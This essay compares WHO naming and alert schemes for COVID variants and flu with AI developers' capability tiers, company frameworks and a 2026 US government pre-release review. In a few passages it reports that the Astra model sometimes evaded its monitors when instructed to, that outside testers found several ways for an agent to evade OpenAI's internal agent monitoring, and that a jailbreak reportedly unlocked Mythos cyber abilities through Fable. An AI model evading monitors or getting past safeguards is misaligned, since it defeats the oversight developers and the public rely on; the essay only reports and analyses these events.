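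Other people supplied the missing names. A Twitter user called BA.2.75 "Centaurus", and *Nature* and the *Guardian* repeated it. Gregory called XBB.1.5 "Kraken", after a sea monster, and NECN's *How COVID Subvariant XBB.1.5 Got Called 'the Kraken'* reports a Boston doctor's concern that such names could spread fear. Nobody yet knew whether XBB.1.5 caused worse disease. The media have since nicknamed an influenza subclade "superflu". *Understanding Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K (J.2.4.1)* warns that this name may suggest unprecedented severity, when scientists had evidence that the subclade could spread widely but no proof that it was more virulent.

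On 15 March 2023, the WHO began classifying Omicron's descendants separately. The WHO, quoted in The Wire, said the old system lacked the "granularity" to compare them with their parent lineages. It also stopped giving Greek letters to variants of interest (VOIs). *Omicron Soup* (Geddes, 2023) lists XBB.1.5 as the only VOI under the new system.

That fixed the classification but left the public with codes instead of names. *A generalized lineage nomenclature for viral genomic epidemiology* confirms that no variant has received a Greek letter since Omicron. It also reports that scientists typically observed between 200 and 1,000 distinct lineages, so the WHO could not have named them all. Saving names for variants that require a new public response is a reasonable compromise, provided the WHO accepts that others will name the rest.

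### What studies of labels have found

Newspapers adopted the Greek letters quickly. Campbell and Lamberts examined 106 articles published in 11 Australian newspapers in the three weeks before and after the announcement. Plain place names, such as "Indian variant", fell from 57% of variant names to 19%, while Greek letters rose from zero to 62%. The tone changed less, and threat remained the most common theme in headlines (29% before, 32% after), although phrases that blamed another country became rarer.

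New names had less success against established ones. *A new infodemiological approach through Google Trends* found that in Italian web searches "Delta variant" overtook "Indian variant", but "Alpha", "Beta" and "Gamma" did not displace "English", "South African" and "Brazilian" variant. Timing may not be the whole explanation, because Delta was also the variant people were newly worried about that summer. Even a successful label can remind people of the old one. The day after the announcement, Nerlich (2021) heard a BBC presenter tell listeners they could think of Delta as "D for Delhi".

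It is less clear that the old names caused prejudice. Masters-Waage, Jha and Reb (2020), in *COVID-19, Coronavirus, Wuhan Virus, or China Virus?*, randomly varied the name of the disease in an article and asked readers about their attitudes to Chinese people. Neither of their two experiments, with 504 and 412 participants, found an effect. In the first, the data were about 21 times more likely if the name made no difference than if it did. But participants read only one article, at a time when they had probably heard all the names many times. The experiments also can't test the stronger reason for avoiding place names, which is that a government may be less willing to report a variant if it expects the variant to carry its country's name.

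Asking people to compare two names directly can overstate how much the softer one reassures them. In December 2022, China changed its name for COVID-19 from "novel coronavirus pneumonia" to "novel coronavirus infection", partly to calm people. Han and Gu surveyed the public a week later and analysed 744 responses in *Does the name of a disease matter?* (2025). When people compared the two names directly, about 65% found the old one more serious or frightening. When each person saw only one name, average ratings of the disease's effect on health were almost identical, at 4.20 and 4.21 out of 7. Some people who had been very ill did find the new name milder.

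These studies suggest that naming an AI alert tier early is worthwhile and that the exact word may matter less than the tier's designers think. But they all concern a disease that people could catch, so there is no reason to expect the same numbers for AI.

### What a company's label describes

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL) originally described both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 the company narrowed the term to safeguards alone. Since then, "ASL-3" has meant that a model has a certain kind of protection, although a reader who learned the term in 2023 could still think it means the model itself is dangerous. The company's 2025 revisions used "CBRN-3" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and "AI R&D-4" for levels of capability, so similar numbers described both capabilities and precautions. Biosafety risk groups and biosafety levels have caused the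 same confusion for decades.

In 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define tests for the next level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Each change had a sensible reason, but the company would have confused fewer people if it had retired the old name when it changed what the name meant.

Labels from different companies are even harder to compare, because they describe different things.

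| Label | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | A model's capability in one domain, at the lower of two thresholds | How well the safeguards work |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | A set of safeguards | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind's early-warning alert | Test results approaching a critical level | Whether the model has reached that level |
| Yellow zone in the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework | A combination of capability, threat and deployment setting | How much of the concern comes from the model itself |

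A buyer can't tell from the labels how dangerous a model rated High for cybersecurity is compared with one running under ASL-3, so a ranking that treated "High" as equal to "level 3" would be meaningless.

A table like the WHO's, with its letters and codes, would not be enough to match companies' tiers, because someone would have to test the models against the same definitions. The WHO's three naming systems all described the same genomes, so matching them was mostly clerical work.

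Readers also mistake capability labels for risk labels. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what Astra can do, and the company believed that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable for release. ThaiCERT's *Preparing for Impact* (2026), a security notice from Thailand, said that OpenAI had placed Astra at its highest cybersecurity "risk level". The mistake is understandable because "critical" sounds like it describes an emergency.

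*How concerning is a SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern?* similarly argues that the word "concern" in the name of the WHO's top class encourages governments to close borders. This is plausible, but governments were also reacting to Omicron's mutations, and the article doesn't separate the two causes. A good notice should include both the tier's name and a plain description of what the model can do. "Can attack well-protected systems unaided" is longer than "Critical" but much harder to misunderstand.

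### One product name, several models

The name "Astra" has already begun to cover as much as "Omicron" did. In August 2026 it meant a model still in development, and in September it meant the model OpenAI released, while the company was also training what it called future versions of Astra. OpenAI later added two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), and then a section on its "dots" agents, which run on Astra. OpenAI also warns in the card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at their launch.

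The exploit scores OpenAI published for Astra reflect the access it gives vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue. By default, the public version reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write a demonstration attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. Someone who reads only "Astra is Critical" might wrongly think every subscriber can use it to attack a browser, or might buy a subscription expecting to test their own network with such attacks.

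The hazard tier should apply to a specific set of weights, identified by a version number, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the restrictions. Each access setting needs a separate statement of what users can do and which safeguards apply. A new version should keep its predecessor's tier until someone tests it, but have its own entry from the first day. Otherwise, a much stronger version could go unnoticed under a familiar name, as Omicron's descendants did.

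### The top tier as advertising

Attackers, defenders and customers all learn from a high capability tier that the model is powerful. In its release notice for Astra, OpenAI called the model "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and said in the next sentence that it was the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Campus Technology put the tier in its headline and combined both claims in its opening sentence.

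The August announcement also came at a convenient time for publicity, because a possible Critical rating fitted well with how OpenAI had introduced Astra. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had introduced the model only days earlier by announcing that it had solved ten long-standing mathematics problems.

But most of this coverage also worked as a warning. SiliconANGLE presented the news as the disclosure of a significant security risk. Much of Campus Technology's article covered the restrictions on access and tests in which Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when instructed to. ThaiCERT served the purpose of an alert by telling technology organisations to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks.

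News coverage can't show whether the label won OpenAI any customers. The label probably added to Astra's reputation, but it also meant delays, expensive monitoring and limits on what customers could do. A company looking for free publicity has cheaper ways to get it. Companies would be much more tempted to use a tier for publicity if it sounded impressive and required almost nothing, so demanding requirements help to discourage this.

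Developers could reduce the overlap between tier announcements and marketing by publishing the tier notice separately from the product launch, in the same format for every model. The notice would not need to include comparisons with rivals or claims about the model's usefulness. Journalists would still write about the most dramatic tier, but they could quote from a notice that wasn't written to promote the model.

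### How often to raise the alarm

Frequent warnings could make people stop listening, though there is little direct evidence of this for virus variants or AI models. The closest evidence comes from *Communicate hope to motivate the public during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which describes surveys of about 500 people in each of eight Western democracies in January 2021. Across the countries, 83% had heard of the new, more infectious variants, 65% were worried about them, and 58% said they followed health advice more closely as a result.

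Those figures show that awareness doesn't always lead to action, but they don't show fatigue. The surveys covered a single month, early in the history of variants, and relied on self-reported behaviour. Testing for fatigue would require following the same people through several warnings, including some false ones.

The WHO assigned ten Greek letters to COVID-19 variants when it launched its naming system, two more before Omicron, and none after it. AI developers would find it harder to use public names so sparingly, since four frontier models appeared during one eight-week biology trial in 2025. If each had come with a public warning, there would have been one every two weeks on average. Many of those warnings would have been false alarms if a small probability of danger were enough to raise a model's tier.

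Different audiences should probably get different notices. Security teams and health agencies should be able to subscribe to every designation in their own domain, including provisional ones. A wider public warning should follow only when a model is the first to reach a tier, or when people outside the company need to do something new. A model that joins several others in an existing tier should be listed in a public register without a wider warning.

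### What a public notice should state

A useful notice lists, in a fixed order, the exact model version, the domain, the tier, whether the tier is provisional or confirmed, how strong the evidence is, what would change the decision, and the date of the next review. It should also include what outsiders should do now.

The WHO's evaluation of XBB.1.5 in January 2023 is a good model for the later items because readers could see what data was missing and roughly when to expect it. According to Prater, the WHO rated its confidence as low because it lacked data from outside the United States. It then asked affected countries to report on the variant's growth within one to three weeks, on immune escape within two to six, and on severity within four to twelve.

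OpenAI's announcement of 7 August 2026 already named the domain, quoted the full definition of Critical, said the result was preliminary and listed the company's precautions. But its phrase "cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, and it gave no test scores, exact version or review date.

The notice below illustrates what OpenAI could have published that day, but OpenAI did not issue it. The italicized entries are invented, and the rest uses only what the company had announced by then.

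| **Illustration only** | **AI model notice, 7 August 2026** |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Astra, in development and not released; *test version A-0806* |
| Domain | Cybersecurity only. This notice does not rate Astra in other domains. |
| Tier | **Provisional Critical.** Astra may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. |
| Previous tier | OpenAI's earlier models reached High, one threshold lower. |
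| Strength of evidence | Preliminary: a few days of internal tests, plus expert assessments. *OpenAI puts the probability that Astra meets the Critical definition at 20% to 50%.* |
| What is not yet known | *Whether Astra can defeat the current protections of widely used products, and how often it would succeed* |
| What would confirm the tier | *Working attacks, without human guidance, on previously unknown flaws in several well-protected products* |
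| What would lower it | *Repeated failure at such attacks in tests by outside experts, with good tools, enough time and checks for deliberate underperformance* |
| Precautions now in force | Isolated testing, restricted network access, stronger protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acts as an agent. OpenAI has paused internal work that doesn't yet meet the new security requirements. |
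| What others should do | *Operators of essential services: check backups and decide who will install urgent repairs. Members of the public: nothing new.* |
| Next decision | *4 September 2026, or before any release if that is sooner* |

The tier's name should include the word "provisional" because headlines leave out most of the rest of an announcement. A busy editor is more likely to keep a qualifier in the label than one in the third paragraph. At least some headlines did keep OpenAI's cautious wording. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) still included the "may" four days later.

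The notice should stay at one web address, with a dated record of every change. OpenAI does this with Astra's system card. The log for September 2026 shows that the company corrected a set of health scores and expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. A hospital that acted on the August notice could then check the same page in September and see that OpenAI had confirmed the tier and what evidence it had used.

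## Who assigns the tier, and under what pressure

South Africa quickly reported Omicron to the WHO, on 24 November 2021. The next evening, Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. The ban took effect on 26 November, hours before the WHO classified Omicron as a variant of concern. European Union governments agreed the same day to suspend travel from seven southern African countries, and from 29 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region. The WHO counted 56 countries with travel measures against Omicron as of 28 November.

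The WHO advised against blanket travel bans, warning that they "will not prevent the international spread" and could discourage countries from reporting and sharing data. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of that sequencing, told *Nature* that cancelled flights were also delaying the chemicals his laboratories needed to study the variant.

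Later studies mostly support the WHO. In *Genomic assessment of invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, Tsui, McCrone and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 115,000 genomes and found over 6,000 separate introductions into England. Six of the eight largest English lineages were already spreading when southern African scientists first reported the variant, and travellers kept bringing it in from other countries after the ban. Tegally, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Cell* that South Africa accounted for no more than 2% of Omicron's spread between countries.

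Some border controls may still work. New Zealand quarantined nearly everyone who arrived and had no known community outbreak of Omicron until January 2022. But a ban aimed at the countries that reported the variant did little to stop it, and it gave the next country that finds one a reason to delay reporting it. Nobody can measure how often countries delay, because variants that governments don't disclose aren't counted.

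### When a developer reports a dangerous model

A developer that announces a dangerous capability faces a similar problem. If findings bring restrictions, the company that tests most thoroughly will face the most restrictions because it will have the most findings.

Let *R* be the cost of the restrictions, *q* the chance that someone else discovers the capability, and *P* the penalty for having hidden it. A developer that reports pays *R*. One that stays silent can expect to pay q × (R + P). Reporting is cheaper when:

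P > R × (1 − q) / q

If the restrictions cost $100 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, reporting is cheaper than concealment only if a developer that is caught faces a penalty of more than $400 million on top of the restrictions. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. With a single penalty of that size, reporting would be cheaper only if the developer put the chance of discovery at about 99% or higher, so such fines add little incentive to report. Developers also care about their reputations, their staff and the harm itself, so most will probably report more than they would on cost alone.

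A developer differs from South Africa in an important way, because it profits from its model and can usually switch it off. It therefore can't fairly call it a punishment to have to delay a dangerous product. It could fairly complain if a rival with an equally capable model avoided the same restrictions by not testing, so an untested model of similar strength should get the same provisional tier.

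### Pressure on two older alerts

The WHO's influenza scale in 2009 had six phases. The highest, phase 6, depended on how widely a new virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people. In May 2009, when the H1N1 "swine flu" virus seemed likely to meet the definition, Britain, Japan and other governments urged the WHO to consider severity before declaring a pandemic. Many national plans were designed for a much deadlier virus. The WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, after 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases.

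The illness was mild for most people, and critics then accused the WHO of declaring a pandemic too quickly. Some governments' vaccine contracts took effect at phase 6, so manufacturers stood to gain from the declaration. A *BMJ* investigation in 2010 reported that experts who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on stockpiling antiviral drugs had taken money from companies that made those drugs. The WHO also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret until August 2010 to shield them from lobbying, but this left outsiders unable to check for conflicts of interest.

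An independent review committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the WHO for needlessly complex phases, for lacking a consistent measure of severity, and for keeping the membership of its advisory committee confidential. The WHO seems to have decided honestly, but its process made that hard to demonstrate.

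In 2002 the United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert with five levels, from green to red. Officials never lowered the national level below yellow, the middle level. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in his 2009 memoir *The Test of Our Times* that two cabinet colleagues, John Ashcroft and Donald Rumsfeld, had pressed him to raise the level just before the 2004 presidential election, after a new video from Osama bin Laden. Ridge saw no intelligence to justify raising it and wondered whether the argument was about security or politics. The level did not change. Frances Townsend, the White House adviser on homeland security at the time, denied that politics played any part, and Ridge softened the suggestion in interviews.

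A president could have benefited from a higher alert, though nobody has shown that the motive was political. Robb Willer (2004) found that government terrorism warnings had raised George W. Bush's approval rating by nearly three points on average. There were no published criteria for each colour and no public record of the discussion, so voters waited almost five years to hear one participant's account.

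In April 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded terrorism alerts with two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert had to describe the threat as specifically as possible, recommend what people should do, and carry an expiry date. An official who wanted an alert for political reasons would therefore have to describe a threat, which is harder than changing a colour.

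### Four possible assessors

An AI developer, an outside evaluator, a national body or an international panel could each assign tiers. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Assessor | Information | Independence | Speed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The best: weights, training records and usage logs | Weak, because it sells the model | Days | Can hold back its own model, but not a rival's |
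| Outside evaluator | Good with deep access, poor without it | Moderate, because it needs the developer's permission | Weeks | None, unless a law or contract grants it |
| National body | Can add secret intelligence about attackers | Independent of the company, but exposed to politicians | Days in an emergency, months for a rule | Can compel companies within its reach |
| International panel | Only what companies and governments share | The broadest membership, but states can lobby it | Months | Advice only |

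The developer can make the first decision fastest. OpenAI announced Astra's possible Critical rating the day after it reached that conclusion, when no outside body could have known as much. An international panel would be far too slow to rate individual models, but it could maintain the definitions and worked examples that everyone else applies, much as the WHO does for variants. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to propose a tier before release, an outside evaluator to publish whether it agrees, and a national body to have the power to raise the tier.

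Current state laws stop well short of that. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and use outside evaluators, as well as a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

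Under both laws the developer still assigns the tier. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework or for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but no official can rule that a threshold is too high or that a model belongs in a different tier. A company with a weak framework therefore has few commitments it could be fined for breaking. Publishing the frameworks still helps, because journalists, investors and rivals can compare what companies have promised.

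### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators gained much better access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees' access. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

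METR had already shown that deep access can reveal problems that outsiders probably could not find. Over three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra.

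METR has a weaker position than a bank examiner. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR can only publish, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining. Redactions are a smaller problem as long as the evaluator may say whether the missing material would change its conclusion. Delays matter more for a tier than for most research, because a dissenting verdict published two months after a model's release comes too late to serve as an alert.

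### A national tier with a secret threshold

The US government began to build its own tier in 2026, with a single threshold. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners jointly with officials. Nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

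There are plausible reasons to classify such a test. A hostile state could learn from a published test which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order's voluntary approach in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), but warned that secret benchmarks could turn it into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

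The public soon had even less information. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

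### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same underlying capabilities as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected users could access, but had more filters. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a person close to the company saying the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

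Three days later, at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities through Fable. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the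 company had not taken requests for a fix seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

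The disagreement was partly about marginal risk. Withdrawing Fable achieved little if the jailbreak exposed only what GPT-5.5 already offered, but the government had good grounds for acting fast if it exposed everything Mythos could do. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to tell which was true. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which is some evidence but not a test result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and added that the government's quarrel with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous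 weapons.

The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued. But Mayer Brown also thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

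On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a chosen group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company added filters that would temporarily send some ordinary coding and debugging to an older model, and promised the government access to future models before release. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, could not establish which changes had persuaded officials. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

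### From a voluntary framework to licensing in practice

OpenAI also gave way, without receiving a letter. On 26 June, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it had to wait for officials to agree in July before releasing the model broadly. Adam Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this showed the framework was voluntary in name only. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that a president with secret criteria could reward friends, for example by giving one political party early access to a model during an election campaign.

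Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision followed an evaluation of the risks and was not based on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said that this kind of letter did not need the interagency review that a licence application gets, and that CAISI, elsewhere in the department, was responsible for assessment. But he also said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. That comes close to conceding Conner's point. A developer may still be free to release a model without asking, but few would risk losing their customers overnight.

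The framework was ready by the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who defended keeping it private: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". According to sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither. It excludes open models, which can't be withdrawn once released. Semafor reported that companies officials had not briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about the framework. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that even those in the room were relying largely on memory. A Semafor column took the milder view that the process was still so undeveloped that there was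 little to hide.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the documents in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials were choosing which products companies could sell, with no legislation behind them and no oversight from Congress. The two sides reached an agreement over the request in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

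Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 30 October in which the government explained why it withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including the seven-page framework. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Another 28 records identified trusted partners, and the government said it had derived those names from confidential customer lists.

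The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly good, since a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest thieves, but there is less reason to withhold the whole framework. One of the grounds for doing so was an exemption for classified information, although the official quoted in August had spoken as if the framework were unclassified. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for Lawfare, lists questions that outsiders couldn't answer by October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may share models with foreign governments. A hospital or an allied government can't prepare for a tier if it doesn't know that the tier exists or which models are in it.

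### Pressure from competitors

Competitors put pressure on developers even when governments don't. OpenAI has a clause that allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model without comparable ones, on the reasoning that one company's restraint achieves little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. That can be true, but OpenAI has to judge its rival's safeguards mostly from outside, and it would benefit from finding them inadequate. If it had an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding the safeguards inadequate for each of ten releases, the chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

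Anthropic has made some of its promises conditional too. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that the company's rewritten policy commits it to delaying development only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This is a serious argument, because a blanket promise to stop might only let a worse developer take the lead. But two companies of similar strength could each believe that the other was ahead, and then neither would delay.

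Companies also face financial pressure. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and racing OpenAI to do so, when the government shut off its best models. A company in that position has reason to avoid both a high tier that might delay a product and a public argument with the officials who could impose one.

A rival's release changes a model's marginal risk but not its hazard, so clauses about competitors should affect only the response, not the hazard tier. If OpenAI ever used its clause, the public notice should still list the model as "Critical" and separately explain which safeguards OpenAI had reduced and why. An outside evaluator should first confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker.

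### Remedies

Published criteria would have helped most in June 2026. Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about the jailbreak, but they would have been arguing over a stated threshold. Officials can publish the definition of a tier and the procedure for applying it while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, whether a published number or a classified assessment, should serve only as a screen that leads to wider checks, including incident reporting and tests for dangerous capabilities. Publication isn't enough by itself. The WHO published its influenza phases before 2009, but they still caused trouble because they ignored severity.

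Separating assessment from response protects the assessor's judgement. If a tier doesn't automatically trigger a vaccine contract or an export ban, fewer people gain or lose from it, so fewer will lobby over it. The WHO's variant classes work this way, yet governments still closed their borders to travellers from southern Africa, so separation does little to protect whoever reports. It also does little good if the assessment stays secret. Kessler described such a separation between his bureau and CAISI, but CAISI's findings were unpublished, so nobody could check whether the response matched them.

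Recorded dissent would have made the Ridge dispute much easier to settle. The US Federal Reserve names the officials who vote against its interest rate decisions, and those officials are used to public scrutiny. Technical experts may speak more freely if nobody can trace a vote to them, which is one reason the Delphi method uses anonymous rounds. An AI panel could publish its members' names and financial interests but report the vote only as a total, such as seven for High and three for Critical, with the minority's reasons. Readers could also see from the split how uncertain the tier was.

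Employees need protection because they are often the first to learn of a danger. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and it requires an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection should extend to contractors and outside evaluators, who may find the same problems and are easier to dismiss.

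Companies need a narrower protection. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule for AI would waive fines for a developer that promptly reported an unexpected capability, but the developer would still have to apply every safeguard required for the model's tier. If concealment also carried a large penalty, reporting would more often cost a developer less than hiding the problem. Pilots lose the waiver if they acted deliberately, and a developer that skipped its tests should lose it too.

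Governments will still want an emergency power to stop a release, and they should have one. Conner proposes that Congress grant it temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. For instance, a restriction could lapse after fourteen days unless the government published its reasons and a judge agreed to extend it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, so under this rule officials would have had to explain them while the model was still offline.

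## How tiers are revised and lowered

In March 2023 the WHO changed its rules for classifying coronavirus variants, which lowered XBB.1.5 from variant of concern to variant of interest even though the virus had not changed. When an AI model's tier falls, readers need to know whether assessors learned something about the model, moved the threshold, or replaced the scheme.

| What changes | WHO example | AI example |
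|---|---|---|
| The tier of one variant or model | Delta loses its place in the top class in 2022 | Astra rises to Critical in September 2026 |
| A threshold | The WHO narrows the definition of a VOC in March 2023 | Anthropic rewords its automated research threshold in April and July 2026 |
| The scheme | The WHO starts to classify each of Omicron's descendants separately in March 2023 | Anthropic stops defining fixed levels for future models in February 2026 |

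### The WHO's changes in 2022 and 2023

The WHO moved Alpha, Beta and Gamma to a list of "previously circulating" variants of concern in March 2022, and Delta in June. Omicron had made up more than 98% of public sequences since February, so Delta stayed in the top class for about four months after it had nearly vanished. The WHO had raised Omicron to that class in only two days. The delay in lowering Delta did little harm, because the class imposed few duties and Delta might have returned. The label "previously circulating" also recorded that Delta's place in the class had once been justified.

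Omicron's spread then made the top class nearly useless. All its descendants inherited its class, so almost every new sequence belonged to a VOC. A health ministry couldn't tell from the class whether a new descendant was worse than the one it was replacing. On 15 March 2023, the WHO therefore began to classify the descendants separately. It also narrowed the definition of a VOC to major evolutionary steps that require major public health interventions.

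Both changes affected XBB.1.5. Under the 2021 criteria, its greater transmissibility might have kept it in the top class even if the WHO had judged it separately. The WHO could have shown whether this was so by publishing the variant's classification under each definition.

The original Omicron lineage moved to the "previously circulating" list at the same time, which left the top class empty. The WHO stressed that Omicron viruses still threatened public health, which an empty top class can obscure. It had changed the system to make additional threats easier to see.

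In October 2023 the WHO broadened its lowest class, variant under monitoring (VUM). A lineage normally needed an early sign of a growth advantage to enter it. The new definition also admitted a lineage with an unusually large number of mutations before anyone could estimate its growth, provided it was spreading in the community in at least two countries within a few weeks. The WHO had already listed BA.2.86 on much the same basis that August. Together, the 2023 changes made the top class harder to enter and the bottom class easier, which suits a scheme meant to draw attention early while raising few public alarms.

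### Nine editions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has published nine editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The table lists the main changes to its thresholds, tests and safeguards. The last column is a judgement about whether each change required more or less of the company.

| Edition | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint instead of a threshold | Looser |
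| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development | Stricter |
| October 2024 | The time limit between full rounds of tests rises from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next level in advance | Looser |
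| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces fixed future levels with safety arguments and starts publishing risk reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic rewords the automated research threshold, and its oversight trust gains power over outside reviews | Narrower threshold, stricter oversight |
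| May 2026 | Anthropic rewords the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| July 2026 | The automated research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Narrower threshold |

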